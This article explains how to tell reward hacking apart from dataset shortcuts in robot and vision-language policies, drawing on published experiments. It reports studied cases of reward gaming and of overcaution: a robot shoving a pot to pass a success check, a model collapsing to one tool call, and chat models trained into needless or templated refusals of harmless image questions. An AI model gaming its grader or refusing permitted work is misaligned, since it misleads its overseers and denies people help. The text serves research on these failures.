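# Telling grader exploitation apart from dataset shortcuts in vision-language policies

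## How vision-language policies are trained and graded

A vision-language policy is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces answers or actions. Examples include robot controllers, navigation agents and chat assistants that discuss photographs. Developers often finish training such a model with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader assigns it a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The grader may be a few lines of code or another large model.

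Developers want a high true score, which means that the model did the task according to a person, the environment or a stronger check not used in training. A high reward is weaker evidence, because the grader may reward something other than the task, or the training data may contain a cue, such as a fixed camera angle, that happens to go with the right output. Engineers need to know which problem they have so that they can decide whether to improve the grader or the data.

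### What goes in and what comes out

Qwen3-VL, a family of chat models from Alibaba, is a typical conversational example. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model processes the picture and text together and writes a text reply. A student might upload a photograph of a geometry exercise and ask for the missing angle, and the reply would usually be some working followed by an answer.

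A robot policy has a similar front end but a very different output. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a controller for a two-armed robot that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes coffee. Its input is the view from three cameras, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and a command such as "make me an espresso". It outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times per second, along with a short text naming the next step, such as picking up the cup. *π0* (2024) describes the company's earlier model, which similarly takes two or three images, a command and a list of joint angles.

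A program can quickly grade a written answer by comparing it with a stored one. A robot's attempt to make an espresso is several minutes of movement, so a person or an automated system has to observe it, or measure some part of it, to score it.

### From pretraining to reward

Training begins with pretraining on a very large, varied body of data. Qwen3-VL was pretrained on roughly 2.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image) from captions, web documents, scanned pages, school exercises and video. Amin and colleagues pretrained an existing vision-language model on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations, along with image and text data from the web. The model learns most of what it can recognise and do during this stage.

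In the next stage, imitation, developers show the model good outputs and adjust it to reproduce them. For a chat model, these outputs are reference answers. Qwen3-VL's set has about 1.2 million samples, two thirds of which include images or video. For a robot, they are recordings of people carrying out the task by remote control. Plain imitation does not score the model's own attempts. The model learns which output goes with which input, and if an irrelevant feature of the input predicts the output as well as the relevant one does, imitation does not favor the relevant one. To guard against one form of this, the Qwen Team removed every mathematics problem with a picture that one of its models could solve without the picture.

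Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own outputs. The Qwen Team assembled about 30,000 queries for the reasoning part of this stage, discarding any image query on which all 16 sampled responses were wrong. For each model, they also dropped queries it already answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

Amin and colleagues had their robot attempt real tasks and labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The reward subtracts a point for every step taken and a large amount for a failed attempt. A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images and the command, how far the robot is from finishing. Actions that turn out well enough relative to that estimate carry the tag "Advantage: positive" in training, and the developers supply the same tag at run time. The method more than doubled completed jobs per hour on some of the hardest tasks.

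A more common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a language model that solves mathematics problems. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (64 in that paper), and the grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps training stable, and a penalty discourages drift from the reference policy, which is the same model before reward training.

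Suppose the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a group contains eight attempts. If two succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, which is common, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies in simulation with success-or-failure rewards, and on a pot-lifting task the standard method had to discard 70% of its earliest batches.

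This arithmetic doesn't depend on how an attempt earned its reward. A trick that works where ordinary attempts fail will often be the only success in its group, so the update strengthens it the most. But the update can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, so the model usually already uses a bad strategy, if only rarely, before reward training makes it more common. This is one reason to keep the reference policy available for comparison.

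### What the grader has to go on

The simplest grader is a fixed rule. When a chat model has to locate an object in a picture, the rule can measure how much the model's box overlaps the correct one, or how far its point is from the correct point. StepFun's Multimodal Intelligence Team used both measures in *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). In a robot simulator, the rule can check physical events. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), success means that object A touches object B but not the table or the robot.

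The overlap rule compares two sets of coordinates, and the contact rule checks the simulator's record of what is touching what. Neither takes the image as input. Such rules measure one thing exactly and don't account for anything else, so the contact rule would give full reward to a robot that flung the object into place.

A learned reward model is a network trained to predict a score, using human preferences between answers or labelled robot attempts. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one for robots. The model takes two camera observations and a goal in words, estimates how much progress the robot made between the two observations, and signals when the task is finished. Because this kind of grader uses images, it doesn't need a simulator and can work on a real robot. However, it has no information about anything the cameras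 don't capture, such as an object hidden behind the gripper.

A reward model is also trained on data, so it can pick up a cue just as a policy can, and will then reward that cue. It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, but the errors are large enough to matter. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as graders of real robot attempts. Their accuracy varied widely across robots and scenes, and even small reward mistakes could affect how much the policy improved.

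The remaining option is to use a general-purpose model as a judge. Developers prompt it with the question, the policy's response and often a reference answer, and ask for a score. This works well for correct but oddly phrased answers, which a string-matching rule would reject. Part of Qwen3-VL's training used two such judges: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can take images, and Qwen3, which takes only text.

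A text-only judge cannot see the picture, so it has to rely on the reference answer for what the picture shows. If the question is how many birds are on the wire and the reference is "seven", a response of "seven" earns full marks whether the policy counted the birds or guessed. Asking the judge to check the policy's reasoning helps somewhat. The StepFun team's verifier, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, was meant to penalise correct answers that rest on flawed or unsupported reasoning. A judge without the picture can catch a step that does not follow from the one before, but it cannot check whether a line the policy describes is in the diagram.

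A judge model can still make mistakes when it sees the images. Deng and colleagues checked whether a robot had hit objects it should have left alone, using either the simulator's contact data or Qwen3-VL's judgment of the visual record. Qwen3-VL's agreement with the contact data was about 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Training with the judge still helped, but less than training with the simulator's collision measures.

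A policy can also satisfy several graders without doing the work they were supposed to measure. The Qwen Team trained a version of their model to use image tools, with one judge scoring the final answer and another scoring the reasoning. In early experiments, the model drifted towards making a single tool call whatever the task required, because that was enough to satisfy both judges. The team added a reward that compares the number of calls with a target set in advance for each task. This was a sensible fix, but the number of calls is also a proxy, because it does not show that any call was useful.

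The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as one of compression. Every grader reduces a rich goal to a number, so behaviours that differ in ways people care about end up with the same number. Rules that check final answers ignore how the model reached them, reward models reduce many people's preferences to one scale, and AI judges pass on their own blind spots.

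### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the people around him. The trainer knew each answer and made small involuntary changes in posture without realizing it, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them. Pfungst found the cue by changing the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner.

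The horse Clever Hans gave mostly correct answers on stage, and counting them would never have exposed the problem, because in an ordinary show the cue he relied on always came with the right answer. Researchers now apply his name to models that are right for the wrong reason, such as an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Such a model relies on something that is not part of the task, and it fails when that feature is missing or suggests the wrong answer.

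Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced a dataset shortcut in a robot. They fine-tuned π0 on two batches of recordings. One batch paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D, so the viewpoint alone was enough to pick the right action. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. The fine-tuning used imitation without any reward, so there was no grader to repair. They recommend collecting more varied data or, where that is impractical, altering the existing recordings to break the pairing.

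Deng and colleagues report what appears to be a case of grader exploitation. Their robot had to lift a can and place it beside a pot. The success check used only the objects' final positions, and some policies learned to shove the pot over to the can. With ordinary GRPO, the rate of such shoves ranged from 0.7% to 7.0% across five training runs. With a rival method, which draws extra training signal from the policy's own uncertainty, it reached 20% in the worst run. When Deng and colleagues added a small bonus for not hitting other objects, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 1.3%. The ranges overlap at the low end, so the bonus mainly removed the runs with high shove rates.

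The training data may also have contributed to the shove. It appeared in some scenes where the can was on the left and the left arm should have picked it up. The policy instead reused a pickup motion it had learned for the right arm and hit the pot in the way. More demonstrations with the left arm might have prevented the collision, regardless of what the success check rewarded.

An engineer watching that training run would have seen a rising reward and perhaps a few odd-looking videos. The reward curve looks the same whether the success check is faulty or the policy is following the camera angle instead of the instruction, so the engineer can't use it to decide which to repair. Rewriting the success check takes an afternoon but only helps if the check is at fault. Collecting new demonstrations can take weeks, and if the grader still accepts the shove, the next round of training may bring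 it back.

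## Definitions of grader exploitation and dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is reliance on a cue that correlates with the correct output in the training data but is not part of the task. Grader exploitation is behaviour that reward training reinforced because the grader scores it above its true score. A policy can have one problem, both or neither, because shortcuts are defined by what its actions depend on and exploitation by the difference between the grader's score and the true score.

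### Dependence on a cue

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, divide what a robot observes into a task feature, u, and a cue, v. When a robot picks up an object, u could be the object's shape and position, and v the texture of the background. A sound policy chooses its action, a, from the task feature alone:

P(a|u,v) = P(a|u)

A shortcut exists when the background helps predict the robot's movement even after the object's shape and position are known. Tong and colleagues measure this dependence with the conditional mutual information I(a;v|u), which is the number of bits the cue v (here, the background) adds about the action a beyond what the task feature u (the object's shape and position) already gives.

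Xing and colleagues produced a robot that always follows the camera viewpoint and ignores the instruction. If each instruction is paired equally often with each of two viewpoints, I(a;v|u) is one bit for this robot. But in the training recordings each instruction came with only one viewpoint, so I(a;v|u) is zero there, just as it is for a sound robot. The test therefore needs combinations of instruction and viewpoint that the training data lack.

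*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers changed the layout, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned to classify by location.

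The equation also does not specify which features belong to the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour was the shortcut cue if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but shape was if they wanted it to find yellow things. Someone has to decide which feature belongs to the task before testing the policy.

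According to Tong and colleagues, a shortcut can form when the cue and the task feature are correlated in the training data and the cue is easier to learn. They also calculate the strength of this correlation when a dataset combines two equally large batches that share no features. If the cue and the task feature vary independently within each batch, their normalised mutual information is 4/(C + 4), where C is the entropy of each feature within each batch, in bits, summed over both features and both batches. With one instruction and one viewpoint per batch, C is 0 and the correlation is 1, the maximum. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints per batch, C is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. More variety within each batch therefore weakens the correlation, even if the batches have no viewpoint in common.

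### Reward above the true score

Let r be the reward and o the true score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A behaviour is grader exploitation only if r is high and o is low on the training distribution, and training reinforced the behaviour because the grader overrated it. The second condition is needed because a lenient grader can overrate a behaviour without reinforcing it. For example, if the reference policy and the trained policy both shove the pot towards the can in 5% of attempts, the success check overrates the shoves but has not made them more common.

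A reward is misspecified when it differs from what its designers want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways this happens, with examples from road traffic. A reward can give the right goals the wrong weights, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little. It can measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average commute time. Or it can cover too small an area, such as only highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

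In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, the policy controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, because the stopped car never reached its destination. The reward was equally misspecified for both sizes of network, but only the larger ones exploited it. The true reward fell for five of the nine misspecified rewards in the study.

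The result also depends on what the true score includes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a true reward that requires both sound reasoning and a correct final answer. By that standard, a grader that gives full marks to a lucky guess scores it too high, though those marks would be accurate if the true score checked only the final answer.

### The grader gap and the cue drop

The grader gap is the average reward minus the average true score on the training distribution. The cue drop is how much the average true score falls when an engineer removes the cue, or arranges the inputs so that the cue no longer correlates with the right output. The table shows the four combinations, with invented scores.

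| | Small cue drop | Large cue drop |
|---|---|---|
| Small grader gap | A robot folds shirts correctly from any camera angle. Reward 0.90, true score 0.90, and 0.88 after the camera moves. | A robot follows the camera angle instead of the instruction. Reward 0.90, true score 0.90, and 0.10 after the camera moves. |
| Large grader gap | A robot shoves the pot over to the can, and the success check accepts it. Reward 0.90, true score 0.30, and 0.28 after the camera moves. | A chat model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker on the X-ray, and its judge also accepts wrong answers that sound thorough. Reward 0.90, true score 0.60, and 0.20 after someone crops out the marker. |

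A robot that drops most cups because its grip is weak shows neither grader exploitation nor a dataset shortcut. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts and a correct grader gives it an average of 0.10, the grader gap is zero. If it drops as many cups on a different tablecloth, the cue drop is also zero. It therefore falls in the same cell as the robot that folds shirts well, and you need the true score to tell them apart. The equation for a sound policy doesn't help, since even a robot that never moves satisfies it.

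The grader gap and the cue drop cannot add up to more than 1. The reward is at most 1, so the gap is at most 1 minus the true score, and the cue drop cannot exceed the true score. If a policy earns high reward for outputs that are almost all worthless, its gap is close to 1 and its true score is close to zero. Its cue drop will then also be close to zero, even if every action depends on a cue. The shortcut may become visible only after someone repairs the grader.

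Averaging can also hide exploitation. If a grader accepts 10 failures and rejects 10 successes in 100 attempts, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a similar gap for each state and action but averages its absolute value, which would give 0.20 here. It therefore makes sense to calculate the gap separately for attempts that include the suspicious behaviour, such as a shove.

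The cue drop depends on how the engineer changes the input. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and scored far worse than random movement. A fall in score points to a shortcut only if the change leaves the task about as easy as before. A misleading cue can also lower the score much more than a missing one.

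Some shortcuts barely affect the true score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which require running code. In one version they put a tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. When they then added the tag to school mathematics problems, the share of searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the model could ignore what it found. The tag changed the model's actions, so P(a|u,v) ≠ P(a|u), but a test of final answers alone would have shown almost no change.

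### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still navigated competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

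This failure is a dataset shortcut, with the training levels as the data. The coin's position is the task feature, the right-hand end is the cue, and the two coincided in every training level. It is not grader exploitation, because the reward was correct and there was no grader gap. The agent received reward only for collecting the coin in training, and none for running past it in the test levels.

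Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. More varied levels fixed the problem without any change to the reward. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In the repeat, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth.

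Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent in a new setting still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it is a mechanism without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but the goal-directed explanation fits better, so an agent that fails by falling into the first pit doesn't qualify.

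Shah and colleagues extend the idea to systems that were not trained with rewards. They gave a language model ten worked examples of algebra, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" They also apply the idea to image classifiers, such as one that recognised wolves by the snow in the picture.

Suppose the CoinRun designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end. That reward is misspecified, because they wanted the agent to get the coin. But because the coin was always at the end during training, rewarding the agent for getting the coin would have given the same rewards and produced the same agent. The grader gap on the training distribution would still be zero, so this would not be grader exploitation either.

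One scheme in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), an essay on AI alignment, classifies failures by applying the original reward in the test environment. It would call the failure reward misspecification for the agent rewarded for reaching the end and goal misgeneralization for the other, even though the two agents are identical. *Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to this scheme on practical grounds, because correcting a reward only for situations that never arise in training does not change the agent. Here, the designers would have to move the coin as well as correct the reward, since correcting the reward alone would give them the same agent back. If they only moved the coin, the agent would earn full reward for running past it, and a grader gap would open.

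### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy reward could make a policy worse by the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

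In other words, the two rewards disagree about which policy is better.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the other two rooms by 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of cleaned rooms, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

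The proxy becomes hackable again if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and never cleans anything else earns 0.9 from both the proxy and the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner. The first robot scores higher on the proxy even though it earns less from the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that can act at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

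Nearly every imperfect grader is therefore hackable, so knowing that a grader is hackable tells us little about any particular policy. The label also doesn't cover the CoinRun agent. That agent was trained on the true reward, so there was no mismatch between the training reward and the true reward, but it still missed the coin.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what happens in training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. This definition covers training that makes a policy worse, but it would miss some exploitation. If training raises the proxy reward from 0.40 to 0.90 and the true reward from 0.40 to 0.60, the policy has improved, so the definition would not count this as reward hacking. But the grader gap is now 0.30, and some of the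 behaviour behind it may be worth removing.

### One failure or two

Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. One of their examples is an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play. On this view, the reward plays the role that labels play in training a classifier, and the algorithm finds an unintended way to score well. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as names for the same behaviour.

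Many learned reward models have dataset shortcuts of their own. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces much of the reward hacking in language models to correlations in human preference data, such as a link between an answer's length and people's approval. Let u be the quality of an answer and v its length. A reward model that favours length has P(r|u,v) ≠ P(r|u), which is the shortcut condition with a reward in place of an action. Training a policy against that model can amplify the bias, as *DynaCF* (2026) describes. In such a case the reward model has a dataset shortcut and the policy exploits it. Better preference data for the reward model would help, but giving the policy more varied questions would not, because the reward model would still favour long answers.

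Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. The Tetris example fits this definition less well. Pausing avoids a loss in any game of Tetris, so training on more varied games would not make it less rewarding. It is also a bad way to play Tetris even in training, before conditions change. To fix it, the developers would have to change the score or disable the pause button. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates these two repairs, since the fault may lie in the reward or in an environment that permits too much, but it describes the boundary as fuzzy.

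Shah and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong generalization. With a wrong objective, the training feedback is incorrect. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but compatible with several goals, and the model learns one that the designers did not want. *Pop quiz* recommends fixing the feedback if it was bad and diversifying the training data if good feedback generalized badly. Its clear example of bad feedback is CoastRunners, a racing game in which a boat learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of following the course, and its clear example of bad generalization is CoinRun.

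This view is more useful for choosing a repair, at least in clear cases. It works less well for sorting every failure, and *Pop quiz* advises against that use because many failures are mixtures. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few rewards would be enough, the rewards are the main cause. If even large changes would barely help, the main cause is how the policy generalizes. Rewards and generalization both affect everything the policy does, so the answer is a matter of degree.

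Researchers can also misidentify the cause of a behavior if they infer it from the fix that worked. Yang and colleagues got rid of the needless searches by changing the grader so that an AI judge deducted 0.5 points for every tool call it considered unnecessary. The tag's effect on searching fell to about zero, but the tag still correlated with factual questions in the training data. The new grader had therefore suppressed a dataset shortcut without removing its cause.

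## Documented cases of each failure

The best evidence of dataset shortcuts comes from robot policies that learned by imitation, because their training used no grader. The best evidence of grader exploitation comes from experiments that compared a model's reward with a separate true score, especially those that trained the same model on several different rewards.

### The camera-angle experiment

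Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on recordings that tied each instruction to one camera. They recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers gave the model the left camera's view and asked for the snack bag, the arm went for the tissue bag.

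In a similar set-up, raters measured the effect by watching a video of every trial with a swapped viewpoint. They scored a trial 1 if the arm clearly did the wrong task, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even clumsily, and 0.5 if the behaviour was ambiguous, such as reaching for a point between the two objects. The average score, called the degree of shortcut learning, was 0.6, and the arm completed the instructed task in only 20% of trials.

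The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The original two objects still appeared from one camera each, but the viewpoint no longer determined the task. The degree of shortcut learning fell to 0, and success rose from 20% to 75%. Using an image-generation model to redraw the original recordings from the other camera's position also helped, but less, with a shortcut degree of 0.15 and 55% success. With only ten trials per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the rise from 20% to 75% is hard to attribute to chance.

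### Why large robot datasets produce shortcuts

Xing and colleagues think ordinary robot data contain the same flaw on a much larger scale. They examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many groups made independently. Each group tends to film a few tasks in a few scenes from a few camera positions, so each sub-dataset has little diversity. The sub-datasets also overlap little, which the researchers call fragmentation. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. The look of the room therefore reveals the sub-dataset, which narrows down the task.

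Three policies trained on this collection showed the expected failure in simulation. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to use the viewpoint, even when the instruction predicts the action just as well, because the sub-datasets look very different but have similar instructions, most of which ask the robot to pick up, move or open something. In a simple linear model, making the viewpoints in two batches t times further apart makes the initial training gradient on viewpoint about t times larger, so the model learns to use the viewpoint first. They hypothesize that the same happens in large policies, which are not linear.

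Adding variety to the training data can make performance worse if each variation appears with only one task. In one simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints. The success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller robot policy, fell to zero on new combinations because every viewpoint identified a single task. The variety has to span several tasks, as it did with the third object. The researchers also found that policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned the correct behaviour, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss the first sign that new data were working.

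### Robot policies that follow the scene

Several tests in 2026 found that policies that score well on standard benchmarks can ignore their instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. It kept the training scenes but asked for other things the robot could do there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. π0.5, the successor to π0, did the new task in 13.2% of trials and the training task in 60.9%. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did the new task in 0.4% and the training task in 78.6%.

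Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary benchmark without instructions. π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of trials, compared with 96.9% with instructions. Its success rate without instructions was only 10.2% in the part of the benchmark where all the tasks share one scene, as you would expect if the scene normally reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained and tested without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version with instructions. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

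Low success on new instructions could mean that the new tasks are harder. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the old task and kept the new instruction. Average success across three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the old object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do. Success was still far below the scores on the trained tasks, and some of the remaining failures may reflect a lack of skill.

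The cue can also be a word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies whose training data linked the word "red" with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the word could still trigger the downward movement. In other trials, a policy ignored the colour in the instruction and grasped whichever object was at the top.

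### How well the remedies worked

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's influence while the robot was running. Their method computes one action with the instruction, a₁, and another without it, a₀, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary action, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a₀, π0.5's success on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, while the rate at which it did the old task fell by more, from 60.9% to 36.2%.

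In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training. They added a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and trained the visual part of the policy to make those predictions fail. This makes the visual cue a less stable guide to the task than the instruction. They tested the method on two LIBERO tasks, each trained from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, an ordinary π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials and never completed the right one. With the new training, it never attempted the wrong task and completed the right one in 48% of trials.

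The results for π0.5 were less reliable. The method worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the policy still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time. Average success on the original pairings also fell, from 66% to 45%. The researchers chose the strength of the classifier's influence using results on swapped pairings, so an engineer would need to know the cue to tune the method this way.

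Gerigk and colleagues also found that the data alone do not determine whether a policy learns a shortcut. Trained on the same recordings, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never did. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version, the rate rose to 45%. Before the new training, SmolVLA completed only 10% of the swapped tasks, but its failures had some other cause.

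*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses shortcut learning by training the policy to predict a summary of what will happen next. A separate network produces the target summaries, and its training encourages it to leave out the viewpoint, background and lighting. In a swapped-viewpoint test, success rose from 0% to 58% and the degree of shortcut learning fell from 0.73 to 0.05. With the same additional video data but ordinary summaries that kept the viewpoint, success was still 0% and the degree of shortcut learning was 0.65. On a real robot, success with swapped cues rose from 29.7% to 80.2%.

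This is the most convincing of the remedies that leave the robot's own recordings unchanged, but it covers only visual cues that researchers can vary artificially. Kim and colleagues point out that it does not address shortcuts based on object layouts or instruction wording.

### Chat models that learned to refuse

The most detailed study of grader exploitation in chat models is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from about 2,400 example responses, and the resulting model served as the reference policy.

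The simplest reward, which they call outcome-only, depends mainly on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot". On a risky question, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. On a harmless question, a refusal loses 1.5 points and an answer earns 1.5. Suppose the model can't tell which kind of question it has, and the probability that the question is risky is p. Refusing then beats answering by an average of

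6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3

points. Refusal is the better bet whenever p is above one third, so the reward favours refusing many questions that are probably harmless.

The grader also doesn't check what an answer says. It adds 0.1 for responses longer than five words and subtracts 0.01 for each word. On a harmless question, six irrelevant words therefore score 1.54, while a helpful 100-word answer scores 0.60.

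Yao and colleagues then improved the reward in two steps. The answer-aware version gives points for words shared with a reference answer and weakens the incentive to refuse. The evidence-aware version also gives points for mentioning things from a list of the image's contents, and deducts points for words in neither the list nor the reference answer.

They name three kinds of hacking, and one response can show more than one:

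- **Decision hacking** is making the wrong choice between answering and refusing because the reward favours it, such as refusing a harmless question.
- **Evidence hacking** is mentioning objects in the image to collect points without using them, as when a stock refusal adds that the picture contains knives.
- **Reward-form hacking** is settling on a template that scores well whatever the question.

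The researchers provoked reward-form hacking by giving 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and penalizing most other responses. After training with GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses counted as hacking, depending on the model's size. With RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, 67% to 68% did. An extreme reward affects training more directly under RLOO because GRPO dampens it by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

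### Separating new failures from old ones

An oracle, meaning a stronger judge that supplies the true score, labelled each response as hacking or not. Its instructions counted needless refusals, stock templates and answers that ignored the question or image. Let y be the trained model's response, y₀ the reference policy's response to the same question, and r the training reward. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all responses that the oracle labels as hacking, and the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among questions on which training raised the reward:

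RHR = P(y is hacking)

NRFR = P(y is hacking | r(y) > r(y₀))

The reward hacking rate cannot show where a failure came from, since the reference policy may have refused the same harmless question in the same words. The newly rewarded failure rate excludes such questions because their reward did not change. Suppose the oracle finds hacking in 20 of 100 responses, and training raised the reward on 40 questions, including 14 of those 20. The reward hacking rate is 20%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 14 of 40, or 35%, so the increases in reward fall disproportionately on bad responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the 2B and 32B models, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

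The separation isn't perfect. If the reference policy gave a long irrelevant answer and the trained model gives a short irrelevant one, the reward rises and the failure counts as new, even though the reference policy also failed on that question. A stricter measure would also require the oracle to have accepted the reference policy's response.

### What better rewards and larger models changed

The table gives the reward hacking rate for each model and reward, on questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

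| Parameters | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

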